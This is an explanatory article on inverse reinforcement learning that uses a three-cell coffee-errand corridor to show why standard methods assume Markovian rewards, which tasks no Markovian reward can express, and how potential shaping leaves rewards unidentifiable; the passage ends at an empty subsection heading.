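# Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian and Sparse Rewards

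## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given a reward, a number that scores each step of a task, and searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. IRL instead recovers the reward from the behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) repeats his statement of it. The learner must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising, using records of the agent's behaviour in varied circumstances, records of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment.

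People want to infer rewards from demonstrations because rewards are hard to write by hand, even for tasks they do well. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver balances following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb and perhaps a mild dislike of changing lanes, and a reward function has to put an exact weight on each. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither felt able to specify the weights. In practice, engineers adjust such weights until the behaviour looks right, but demonstrating the task is usually easier.

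A learner could also copy the demonstrator's actions without inferring a reward. The usual argument for inferring one is that copied actions stop working when the environment changes, whereas a reward lets the learner work out new ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) cites an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to walk from demonstrations and then lost the use of two legs. The ant failed completely under an imitation method whose learned signal mixed the task with the original body's dynamics. It found a new crawling gait when given a reward that Fu and colleagues had tried to separate from those dynamics.

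### States, actions and values

The standard model of a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition dynamics T(s′|s,a), which give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s,a,s′) for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. (Many papers simplify the reward to R(s), a function of the state alone.)

A robot starts in the middle of a three-cell corridor, with an office in the left cell and a coffee machine in the right cell. At each step it moves one cell left or right, or stays where it is if it moves into a wall. The three cells are the states. The robot's full task is to fetch coffee and then deliver it to the office, but the definitions can be illustrated with a simpler task, in which entering the coffee machine's cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other step gives a reward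 of 0.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is its discounted total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so a reward counts for less the later it comes. The value V^π(s) is the expected return of a robot that starts in s and follows π. The value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and follows π afterwards. An optimal policy makes V as large as possible in every state, and its values, V* and Q*, satisfy the Bellman equation:

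Q*(s,a) = Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV*(s′)],  where V*(s) = max_a Q*(s,a)

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. With γ = 0.9, moving right from the middle cell is worth 1. Moving left takes the robot to the office, two steps from the machine, so that action is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. The two-step delay lowers the value by 0.19.

### The inverse problem

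In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner is not given the reward function R. It still has the states, actions, transition dynamics and discount factor, along with demonstrations, which are trajectories that record the states the demonstrator visited and the action it took in each. The task is to find a reward under which those choices make sense.

Inferring a reward is computationally demanding because the learner generally has to solve the forward problem for each candidate reward it checks. A more fundamental difficulty is that many rewards fit any given behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits every behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. The early methods differ mainly in how they choose among the rewards that fit.

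**Margins.** In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. They proposed choosing from these the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from worse policies, which a linear program can find efficiently.

Abbeel and Ng turned the idea into an iterative algorithm. They describe each state by a list of features φ(s), such as "in the right lane" or "in collision", and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, w·φ(s). A policy's value is then w·μ, where μ lists the policy's average discounted total for each feature. In each round, the learner looks for weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and repeats until the margin is smaller than a tolerance ε.

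If a policy's feature totals lie within ε of the demonstrator's, the two policies' values differ by at most ε under every weighting of length 1 or less, including the true one. The learner can therefore perform about as well as the demonstrator without finding the demonstrator's reward, and Abbeel and Ng say their algorithm may not find it.

The method was tested on a driving simulator, with two minutes of demonstration for each of five styles, including one that avoided collisions and one that hit as many cars as possible. Judging by inspection of the resulting driving, the learner reproduced all five. The learned weight on collisions was −0.08 for the careful driver and +0.23 for the aggressive one. The signs match the two styles, but there was no explicit true reward to compare the weights with.

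Margin methods are harder to apply when the demonstrator makes mistakes, because there may be no reward that makes the recorded behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

**Bayesian inference.** Ramachandran and Amir allow for mistakes from the start. They put a prior probability on each possible reward and update it on the demonstrator's actions. That requires a model of how a demonstrator with a given reward would act, and theirs is the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality:

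P(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(βQ*(s,a′))

or, more briefly, P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ*(s,a)). Better actions are exponentially more likely, and β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks them. In the corridor, a demonstrator on the simple coffee errand moves right from the middle cell with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.19β)). At β = 0 that is a coin toss. At β = 1 it is 55%, at β = 10 it is 87%, and at β = 50, the setting that Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, chose for their gridworlds, it is above 99.99%. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a number for one means little without the other.

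To infer the reward, the learner uses the formula to compute how probable the robot's actions are under each possible reward. Suppose it considers only two rewards, which it starts out thinking equally likely: 1 for reaching the machine, or 1 for reaching the office. In either case, the run ends on arrival. The learner sees the robot move right from the middle. At β = 10, that move has probability 0.87 under the first reward and 0.13 under the second, so the learner now assigns the first reward a probability of 0.87. Each further run that starts with the same move multiplies the odds in favor of the first reward by about 6.7, so after three runs in total they are about 300 to 1.

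Real problems have far too many candidate rewards to list. Ramachandran and Amir therefore sample rewards using a random walk that visits each one in proportion to its probability. They prove that the best single policy is the one that is optimal for the average reward. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and good but suboptimal demonstrators, their estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm.

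Two of their assumptions matter for what follows. First, they suggest a Laplacian prior, peaked at zero, for tasks in which most states carry negligible reward. They show that Ng and Russell's algorithm amounts to picking the most probable reward under this prior, so it already favored rewards concentrated in few states. Second, they assume that the demonstrator's policy does not change with what it did or saw earlier. This lets the learner multiply the probabilities of separate actions, looking only at the state in which each was taken.

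*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) assigns probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. Many distributions over paths would reproduce the demonstrator's average feature totals, so the method uses the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those totals. If each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Fitting raises a feature's weight if the demonstrator accumulates more of that feature than the model predicts, lowers it if less, and stops when the totals match.

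A small road map shows how the path model differs from the action-by-action model. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road before splitting. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. In the action-by-action model, the driver first chooses between two equally likely roads, so the separate route gets one half and the other two get one quarter each, purely because of where the fork is.

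Ziebart and colleagues tested both models, along with a margin method, on over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. For 53% of the held-out trips, the path model's predicted route matched at least 90% of the distance driven. The figure was 50% for the action model, 47% for the margin method, and 43% for a rule that always picks the fastest route. The path model's gain over the action model is statistically significant but small. The test measures how well each model predicts routes, but it does not directly check whether the learned costs are the drivers' own.

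The path formula is only an approximation when actions have uncertain outcomes. Rawat and Rust explain that the 2008 version then leans towards risk-taking, and that Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices. The corrected model is again noisy-rational, with P(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a)), but Q now allows for the demonstrator's future noise as well. In the Bellman equation, the maximum over actions gives way to a smoothed version:

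V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(βQ(s,a))

On the road map, with no discounting, this again gives each route a probability of one third. Economists had arrived at the same formula in the 1980s by treating the apparent noise as factors that the decision maker can see and the observer cannot. Under that interpretation, the demonstrator may be making no mistakes.

### How IRL is used now

The field began with these methods, and in their original form most of them suit small problems with known transition dynamics. Rawat and Rust describe how larger-scale methods replaced hand-picked features with neural networks, and exact solutions with estimates from sampled transitions. The largest published application that they know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a route-preference reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. Developers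 of self-driving cars use IRL to predict trajectories and guide vehicles in unfamiliar surroundings. In a 2026 study of serialised fiction, Lee and colleagues included each chapter's text in the state, inferred the reward readers get from the chapter, and used that reward to compare ways of charging for episodes.

### Markovian, non-Markovian and sparse rewards

Every reward so far has been Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A non-Markovian reward also depends on earlier events. The robot's full job has a non-Markovian reward. If the robot has already been to the coffee machine, entering the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. If it has not, entering the office gives no reward. The state records only which cell the robot is in, not whether it is carrying coffee. The corridor simplifies a gridworld from Toro Icarte and colleagues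 (2020) in which the demonstrator takes coffee to an office while avoiding decorations. Topper and colleagues also used this gridworld.

A sparse reward is one that is zero at almost every step. Sparseness concerns how often the reward arrives, and whether a reward is Markovian concerns what it depends on, so a reward can be either, both or neither. The corridor has room for all four cases:

| | Markovian | Non-Markovian |
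|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 for reaching the machine | 1 for reaching the office after visiting the machine |
| Not sparse | −1 for every step until the robot reaches the machine | −1 for every step before the robot has coffee, −2 for every step while it carries a cup that is going cold |

Some papers also use "sparse" more loosely, for rewards that are non-zero in few states. Abbeel and Ng use it this way for a grid in which only a few large regions have non-zero rewards. A demonstrator that stays inside one of those regions can collect a reward at nearly every step, so the grid's reward is not sparse in the sense used here.

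The quickest run on the full job is right, left, left. The rewards are 0, 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 the return is 0.81. In a corridor of a hundred cells, the only reward would still come at the end, so almost every step would have a reward of 0. In the three-step run, the robot is in the middle cell twice, and it goes right the first time and left the second. Its last move, from the middle cell into the office, earns a reward of 1, but the same move at the start of the run would have earned 0.

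## Why standard methods assume Markovian rewards, and which tasks that rules out

A learner that observes the robot move left from the middle cell must calculate how likely that move is under each candidate reward. If the reward is Markovian, the learner can ignore how the robot reached that cell. The return is the sum of rewards already collected, which no action can change, and future rewards, which depend on the current state and what the robot does next. The best action is therefore the same whichever path the robot took. Gaon and Brafman (2019) recall in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* that every Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

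The Bellman equation depends on this. The corridor has three cells and two moves, so Q* is a table of six numbers, and a computer can find them by applying the equation repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. The noisy-rational model turns the table into six action probabilities. The probability of a demonstration, however long, is then a product of entries from that short list. (It also includes the transition probabilities, but these are the same under every candidate reward and cancel out.)

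A reward over whole histories has no such table. In its most general form, it assigns a separate number to every possible sequence of states and actions. Starting from the middle cell and ignoring the rule that ends a run, the corridor has 2 histories of one step, 4 of two steps, 2,046 of ten steps or fewer, and more than two million of twenty steps or fewer. The Bellman equation still holds if each history counts as a state, but the learner must then compute millions of values for each candidate reward. It also has almost no data, because a demonstration gives no information about the reward for a history it does not contain. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives this growth as one reason to doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

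### The coffee errand without memory

The demonstrator's run on the full errand (right, left, left) visits the middle cell twice. A learner that records only the current cell can't distinguish the two visits, so it counts one move right and one move left from the same state. Further demonstrations add equally to both counts. Under the noisy-rational model, equal probabilities mean equal Q-values, so the learner infers that the demonstrator is indifferent between the two directions.

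With γ = 0.9, one reward that fits this exactly gives 1 for entering the office, which ends the run, and 0.19 for each entry into the coffee machine's cell. From the middle, going left is worth 1, and going right is worth 0.19 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 1. This reward omits the rule that coffee comes first, though it looks plausible because the office and the machine both matter to the demonstrator.

Suppose an agent copies the inferred 50/50 policy until it reaches the office. Half the time its first move is left, and it arrives with no coffee. Otherwise it fetches coffee, returns to the middle and chooses at random again, perhaps going back to the machine several times before it reaches the office. So it delivers coffee in half of its runs, whereas the demonstrator delivered it every time.

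Without randomness, a memoryless robot cannot deliver coffee at all. If it always goes right from the middle cell, it never reaches the office, and if it always goes left, it never reaches the machine. Every Markovian reward on the three cells makes at least one deterministic, memoryless policy optimal, so no such reward can make delivering coffee the only optimal behaviour.

Adding one bit of memory to the state solves the problem. The bit is 0 until the robot visits the machine and 1 afterwards, and each state is now a pair (cell, bit). The demonstrator's two visits to the middle are now to different states, with one consistent choice in each. The robot gets a reward of 1 for entering the office with the bit at 1, and 0 otherwise, so the reward is Markovian again. The table of Q-values grows from six entries to at most twelve.

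Adding the bit greatly improves the fit. Without it, the demonstrator's two choices in the middle cell have probabilities p and 1 − p, whose product is at most 1/4, so no Markovian reward on the three cells can give the demonstration a probability above 1/4. With the bit, the true reward and β = 50 give it a probability of about 0.99. Over ten demonstrations, the probability is roughly 0.89 with the bit and at most about one in a million without it. A learner that considers only memoryless explanations never makes this comparison, so it returns the best of them even though they all fit poorly. Memoryless IRL also failed in experiments by Memarian and colleagues on history-dependent tasks.

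Gaon and Brafman give everyday examples of such tasks, including serving food only if the cook has washed their hands and kept them clean since, and bringing coffee only if somebody has asked for it. They point out that a reinforcement learning agent whose state leaves out the outstanding request may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how common requests are and how large the penalty for making coffee is.

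### Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

The coffee errand is one example, and Abel and colleagues asked the question in general. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a Markovian reward. The environment and its states are fixed. A task can be any of three things:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy is worse
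- a partial ordering of policies, such as some great, some good and some to avoid
- a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, such as "reach the goal in under thirty steps, or at least the subgoal in under twenty"

They prove that each type includes tasks that no Markovian reward expresses. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the acceptable policies are always-left, always-right, always-up and always-down. If always-left and always-up are both optimal, then left and up are both optimal actions in every cell, so a policy that goes left in some cells and up in others is optimal too. A Markovian reward scores each choice separately, so it cannot depend on whether the choices match.

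A smaller example has the structure of the logical function XOR ("one or the other but not both"). An agent passes through two states in turn and picks action 1 or action 2 in each. The acceptable policies are the two that pick different actions in the two states. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two actions in the first state, and y₁ and y₂ the (discounted) rewards in the second. The acceptable policies have values x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, and the unacceptable ones have values x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. Each pair of values adds up to x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂, so no choice of rewards can give both acceptable policies higher values than both unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues note that changing the discount factor or the transition dynamics does not help.

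Some of these failures go away if acceptable policies don't have to be exactly equal. Suppose that, in the same two states, every policy is acceptable except the one that picks action 2 both times. No Markovian reward makes the three acceptable policies equal and the fourth worse, because making the three equal forces x₁ = x₂ and y₁ = y₂, which makes the fourth equal too. If the three only need to be near-optimal and better than the fourth, a slightly lower reward for action 2 in each state is enough, but no Markovian reward meets even this looser requirement for XOR.

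Abel and colleagues use a linear program to test whether a Markovian reward can express a given task. For each policy they compute ρ(s,a), the expected discounted number of times that it takes action a in state s. The policy's value is the sum of R(s,a)ρ(s,a) over all states and actions, the same method as Abbeel and Ng's feature totals. "Policy g is better than policy b" is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The program finds rewards that keep the acceptable policies equal in value and maximise the margin ε by which they beat the others. If the largest ε is above zero, the program returns the reward. Otherwise, no Markovian reward expresses the task.

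Comparing all policies would be infeasible because their number grows exponentially with the number of states. The program only needs to compare the acceptable policies with their neighbours, meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. From any unacceptable policy, a series of single-state improvements leads to an optimal policy. The constraints ensure that the optimal policy is acceptable, so the series must pass through a neighbour. That neighbour is at least as good as the starting policy, and every acceptable policy beats the neighbour, so every acceptable policy also beats the starting policy. The test runs in polynomial time.

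Abel and colleagues then ran the test on random tasks. Most of their environments had four states and three actions, with γ = 0.95 and two acceptable policies. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point and varied six factors, including the number of states, the randomness of the transitions and how much the acceptable policies differed. In nearly all settings, some tasks were inexpressible. The expressible fraction fell when there were more acceptable policies or when they differed more, as the XOR argument would suggest.

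This shows that the counterexamples are not isolated cases, but it is weak evidence about how often the problem arises in practice, because the tasks people want done are not random sets of policies. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may be specific to their choice of environments.

### Trade-offs, risk and what could have happened

If a task is nothing more than a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, every task has a Markovian reward. The reward is 0 when the agent takes the policy's action and −1 when it takes any other. Following the policy always earns 0, and any departure earns a negative reward, so the policy is optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses this construction, and *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses +1 and −1 to the same effect.

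In IRL, some Markovian reward always fits a deterministic, memoryless demonstrator, even if it is only one that rewards whatever action the demonstrator takes in each state. A good fit is therefore poor evidence that the reward captures what the demonstrator wants.

Skalse and Abate define a task more strictly, as an ordering of all policies that the reward must reproduce in full. They argue that a learning algorithm rarely finds the best policy in complex environments such as robotics, so the reward must also correctly rank the mediocre policies the agent is likely to end up with. Under this definition, they study three families of tasks and find that Markovian rewards can express almost none of them.

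Suppose an agent has several reward functions and a rule for ranking policies by their expected totals. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markovian reward can reproduce that ranking only if the rule is equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum of the totals. This excludes maximising the lowest total, giving one objective strict priority over another, and maximising one objective subject to a minimum level of another, except in degenerate cases where only one of the objectives matters.

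The reason is easiest to see with the worst-off rule. Policy A earns 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second, policy B earns 0 and 1, and policy C tosses a fair coin at the start and then follows A or B. C's expected totals are ½ and ½, so the rule ranks it above both A and B, whose worst totals are 0. But under any single reward, C's value is the average of A's and B's, so C cannot rank above both.

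Many people would take a certain 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists model this risk aversion by applying a concave function, one that flattens out as its input grows, to the total payoff. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markovian reward can reproduce the effect of this function. If γ is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so it cannot be a curved function of the other.

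Skalse and Abate point out a limitation of the theorem: it covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those that a particular environment makes impossible. In a tree-shaped environment, where no state can be reached by two routes, a suitable reward does exist. But building it would require detailed knowledge of that environment, and the reward would not carry over to another.

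Risk aversion can also make the best action depend on past rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that receives a random first reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. It maximises its average total reward minus a penalty on the variance of that total. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with mean 1.5 and variance 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, with no variance. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, choosing the opposite is better, and the agent must remember its first reward to do so.

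**Possibility.** Skalse and Abate's last family, modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever going back. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express this instruction by penalising every state from which there is no way back. But someone has to identify those states first, and they can change if, for example, a door starts locking behind the robot. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward reproduces a modal task's ordering in every environment, unless the task doesn't actually depend on the transition dynamics.

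This matters for IRL because the usual argument for inferring a reward is that it still works when the environment changes. A learner that watches a demonstrator keep its exits open might infer a list of places to avoid that works in that building but would be useless in a different one. Skalse and Abate observe that most reward-learning algorithms fit a single Markovian reward, so they use the wrong model whenever the task comes from one of these families.

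### Adding memory to the state

The standard view is that a non-Markovian reward is a sign of a badly chosen state. If the reward depends on whether somebody has asked for coffee, the request should be part of the state. Gaon and Brafman say that such state augmentation is always possible except in pathological cases. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove already treated it as the obvious remedy in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), but they warned that choosing the extra variables well takes "considerable cleverness", especially if the enlarged state space is to stay small. They therefore automated the choice. The designer writes the rewarded behaviour as a logical formula about the past, and an algorithm works out which facts about the past the formula depends on and adds them to each state.

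A more recent device is the reward machine, a finite-state machine that takes labels for task-relevant events as input, tracks progress and outputs rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of a miner who must find equipment, then dig up gold or platinum, then reach a marketplace. Selling gold gives a reward of 1, and selling platinum gives 1.1. A reward machine can represent this task with five nodes: nothing yet, equipped, carrying gold, carrying platinum, and sold. The miner's location and the current node together contain everything the reward depends on, regardless of how long the miner has been moving around.

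The remedy works for rewards that need only a finite memory. It fails if the agent is rewarded for bringing exactly as many coffees as people have ordered and the number of orders has no limit, because a finite machine cannot count without an upper limit.

Bowling and colleagues give the most complete answer to which goals a Markovian reward can represent. They examine Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, or between gambles over histories, and look for the exact conditions under which a Markovian reward represents it.

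Four of the conditions are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Every pair of gambles must be comparable (completeness), and the preferences must contain no cycles (transitivity). Mixing the same third option into both gambles must not reverse the preference between them (independence). If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C must be as good as B (continuity). These four conditions already guarantee a utility u(h) for every history h, and the reward at each step can then be defined as the change in utility that the step produces. But this reward depends on the entire history, so in general the agent or its designer would need to remember all of it to compute the reward.

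The fifth axiom is what makes the reward Markovian. Take two continuations A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

for some factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depends only on the step. An earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures, but it cannot create a difference or reverse one. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markovian reward exists if and only if all five axioms hold, and they have formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean. The discount factor in their theorem may vary from step to step, so a single fixed γ, as in most IRL, requires still more of the preference.

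The coffee errand violates the fifth axiom. Let A be "go left from the middle into the office" and B "go right from the middle". On their own, both are worth 0. If a step away from the coffee machine comes before each, A has positive value while B is still worth 0. The axiom would then require γ(t) × 0 to be positive for some γ(t). Including the memory bit in the state removes the contradiction because "in the middle with coffee" and "in the middle without coffee" become different states. XOR violates the same axiom, and adding a record of the first action to the state fixes it. Bowling and colleagues say that augmenting the state also handles the variance example.

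Adding memory does not help with a goal that breaks the other axioms. The worst-off rule ranks A and B equally but prefers a coin toss between them to either one, which violates independence. This argument applies to any reward, including one that depends on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward subject to a constraint on another can violate both independence and continuity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a more philosophical restriction, that a reward can encode only goals whose values can all be compared and traded off against one another. Adding memory therefore works well for the coffee errand and most tasks with a sequence of steps, but not for everything on Skalse and Abate's list.

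### Who knows what to remember

The reply also assumes that someone already knows the task. A designer who wants coffee delivered knows that coffee matters and can easily add the bit. An IRL learner has to infer the task, so its memory must be chosen before it is clear what that memory should record.

Even the three-step demonstration doesn't determine which bit of memory to add to the state. A bit for "has visited the machine" separates the two visits to the middle cell, but so does a bit for "has made at least two moves". Either bit makes the demonstrator's behaviour deterministic and memoryless in the enlarged state, so the +1/−1 construction gives a reward that makes this behaviour optimal. The two bits lead to different behaviour when the robot starts at the coffee machine and steps left into the middle cell. With the first bit, it continues to the office, but with the second, it returns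 to the machine because it has made only one move.

Reinforcement learning agents face a milder version of this problem, because they receive rewards. Gaon and Brafman's agent explores, records which runs earned a reward and which did not, and uses an algorithm to find a small finite-state machine that separates the two. It adds the machine's current node to its state and keeps learning, revising the machine as new runs contradict it. They prove that one version converges to an optimal policy if a finite-state machine can track the rewards and the agent keeps exploring. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, train the memory and the policy together, adjusting both to raise the observed reward. On a range of history-dependent tasks, their method outperformed methods that train the memory to predict future observations.

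An IRL learner cannot use either method as it stands, because it observes no rewards. Its demonstrations are also typically all successes or near-successes, so it has no failed runs to compare them with. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn IRL practitioners that a reward may describe an agent's preferences poorly unless those preferences are known to satisfy the required axioms, and usually nobody has checked whether they do.

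Kar and colleagues note that a memory large enough to store the full history loses nothing. This is true for an agent maximising a known reward, but a learner inferring one again faces millions of separate values. Each history also becomes its own state, so the +1/−1 construction works for any deterministic behaviour. A learner with too much memory can therefore explain any behaviour but gives no predictions for histories it has not seen, while one with too little mistakes a purposeful demonstrator for an indifferent one. The learner has to infer the memory along with the reward, and it needs some reason, such as a preference for small machines, to choose one memory over another.

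## What perfect demonstrations leave undetermined

Suppose the learner's state already includes the right memory, so that the demonstrator's reward is Markovian, and the learner can watch for as long as it likes. If the demonstrator keeps trying every action in every state, the learner can find the exact policy by counting how often each action follows each state, and can find the transition dynamics the same way. The policy and dynamics are all that behaviour in this environment can reveal, and the learner still can't work out the reward from them.

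A reward is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it up to stated differences. The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the observed behaviour would be optimal, or as close to optimal as the model assumes. Most early methods choose one reward from this set, but some newer work tries to describe the whole set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), for example, builds it from several imperfect demonstrators. The learner keeps only the rewards under which each demonstrator's behaviour is within an allowed amount of optimal.

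A reward of zero everywhere is always in the set if the learner assumes only that the demonstrator acts optimally. When runs never end, so is any other constant reward, because c per step gives a return of c/(1 − γ) under every policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no amount of further observation removes constant rewards from the set, because an agent with nothing to gain may happen to behave exactly like one with a goal. They therefore require a method to find the right reward only when the true reward isn't constant. (When runs can end, a constant reward is no longer neutral, because it makes long runs better or worse than short ones.)

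### One free number for each state

A demonstrator that makes mistakes reveals more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study one that maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices. This "entropy-regularised" demonstrator follows the corrected noisy-rational model of Ziebart and colleagues, with λ = 1/β. If r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, then

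π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ),  where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]

Taking logarithms and substituting for Q gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The learner knows π, γ and the transition dynamics, and Cao and colleagues assume that it knows λ too. It could therefore compute the reward if it knew V, the value of each state. But the policy contains no information about V, and replacing V with any other function of the state would also give a reward consistent with the policy.

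To see why, pick an arbitrary function v(s) and use it in place of V to define a new reward:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Rearranging, r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Putting this into the smoothed Bellman equation gives

λ log Σ_a exp((λ log π(a|s) + v(s))/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ_a π(a|s) = v(s)

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the Bellman equation for the new reward. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, which means that v really is the value function of a demonstrator with this reward. Its policy is exp((λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − v(s))/λ), which is just π(a|s), the policy that the learner observed.

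The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). For a demonstrator with λ = 0.1 that moves right from the middle of the corridor 87% of the time, this reward is −0.014 for moving right and −0.204 for moving left. All states have the same value under this reward, so the future doesn't affect the choice, and the demonstrator just likes stepping right. The learner can't distinguish this demonstrator from one that wants to reach the coffee machine. Cao and colleagues describe the basic difficulty of IRL as behaviour mixing immediate rewards with preferences over future states.

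Perfect demonstrations reveal the policy, but the policy contains too few independent numbers to determine the reward. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, since those in each state must add up to 1, so n numbers remain free. In a three-cell corridor with two actions, where runs never end, the learner must infer six rewards from three probabilities.

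The free numbers correspond to a transformation called potential shaping, which *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studies. Each state s has an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and a step from s to s′ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Over an endless run, the discounted additions cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Actions can't affect that amount, so the optimal policies stay the same. The paper also proves a converse, that any other change except multiplying the reward by a positive number changes which policies are optimal in some environment.

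Replacing V with v in Cao and colleagues' formula has the same effect, on average over next states, as shaping with Φ = V − v. The feasible reward set therefore consists of the true reward and every reward that potential shaping can produce from it. A constant shift is the special case in which every state has the same potential. Shaping can also turn a sparse reward into one that pays at every step, so it is impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether a reward is sparse.

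### Rewards that depend on the next state

The formula above treats the reward as a function of the state and action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) also lets it depend on the next state. This adds another ambiguity, which the paper calls S′-redistribution, where the rewards for an action's possible next states change but their expected value stays the same.

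Suppose the corridor floor is slippery. Moving right from the middle cell takes the robot to the coffee machine with probability 0.8 and leaves it where it is with probability 0.2. A reward of 1 for reaching the machine and 0 for slipping has an expected value of 0.8. So does a reward of 0 for reaching the machine and 4 for slipping, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. An action's Q-value depends only on the expected reward and the value of the states that follow, so the two rewards produce identical behavior. The behavior would start to differ if the floor dried out. The reward for an impossible transition can be any number, since it has no effect on the average.

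Skalse and colleagues work out exactly what remains open for several kinds of data:

| What the learner knows exactly | What can still change in the reward |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator's Q-values | Successor redistribution |
| The policy of a noisy-rational demonstrator with known β | Successor redistribution and potential shaping |
| All the optimal actions in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

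The result for noisy-rational demonstrators holds whether or not the model allows for the demonstrator's future mistakes. In practice the learner sees trajectories, so it also learns nothing about rewards in states the demonstrator can't reach.

Optimal demonstrations constrain the reward function the least. Skalse and colleagues describe the reward changes they permit using a new value Ψ(s) for each state, which can be anything. An action's expected new reward plus γE[Ψ(s′)] must equal Ψ(s) if the action is optimal, and must be lower, by any amount, if it isn't. The demonstrations therefore show which actions are worse, but not how much worse.

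How often a noisy-rational demonstrator makes mistakes shows how much better one action is than another. If it moves right 87% of the time and the noise parameter λ is 0.1, the gap between the two Q-values must be 0.1 × log(0.87/0.13), or about 0.19. An imperfect demonstrator is therefore more informative than a perfect one, but only if the noise has exactly the assumed form. The learner must also know λ to recover the scale of the reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are rarely either perfectly optimal or exactly noisy-rational.

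### When the ambiguity does no harm

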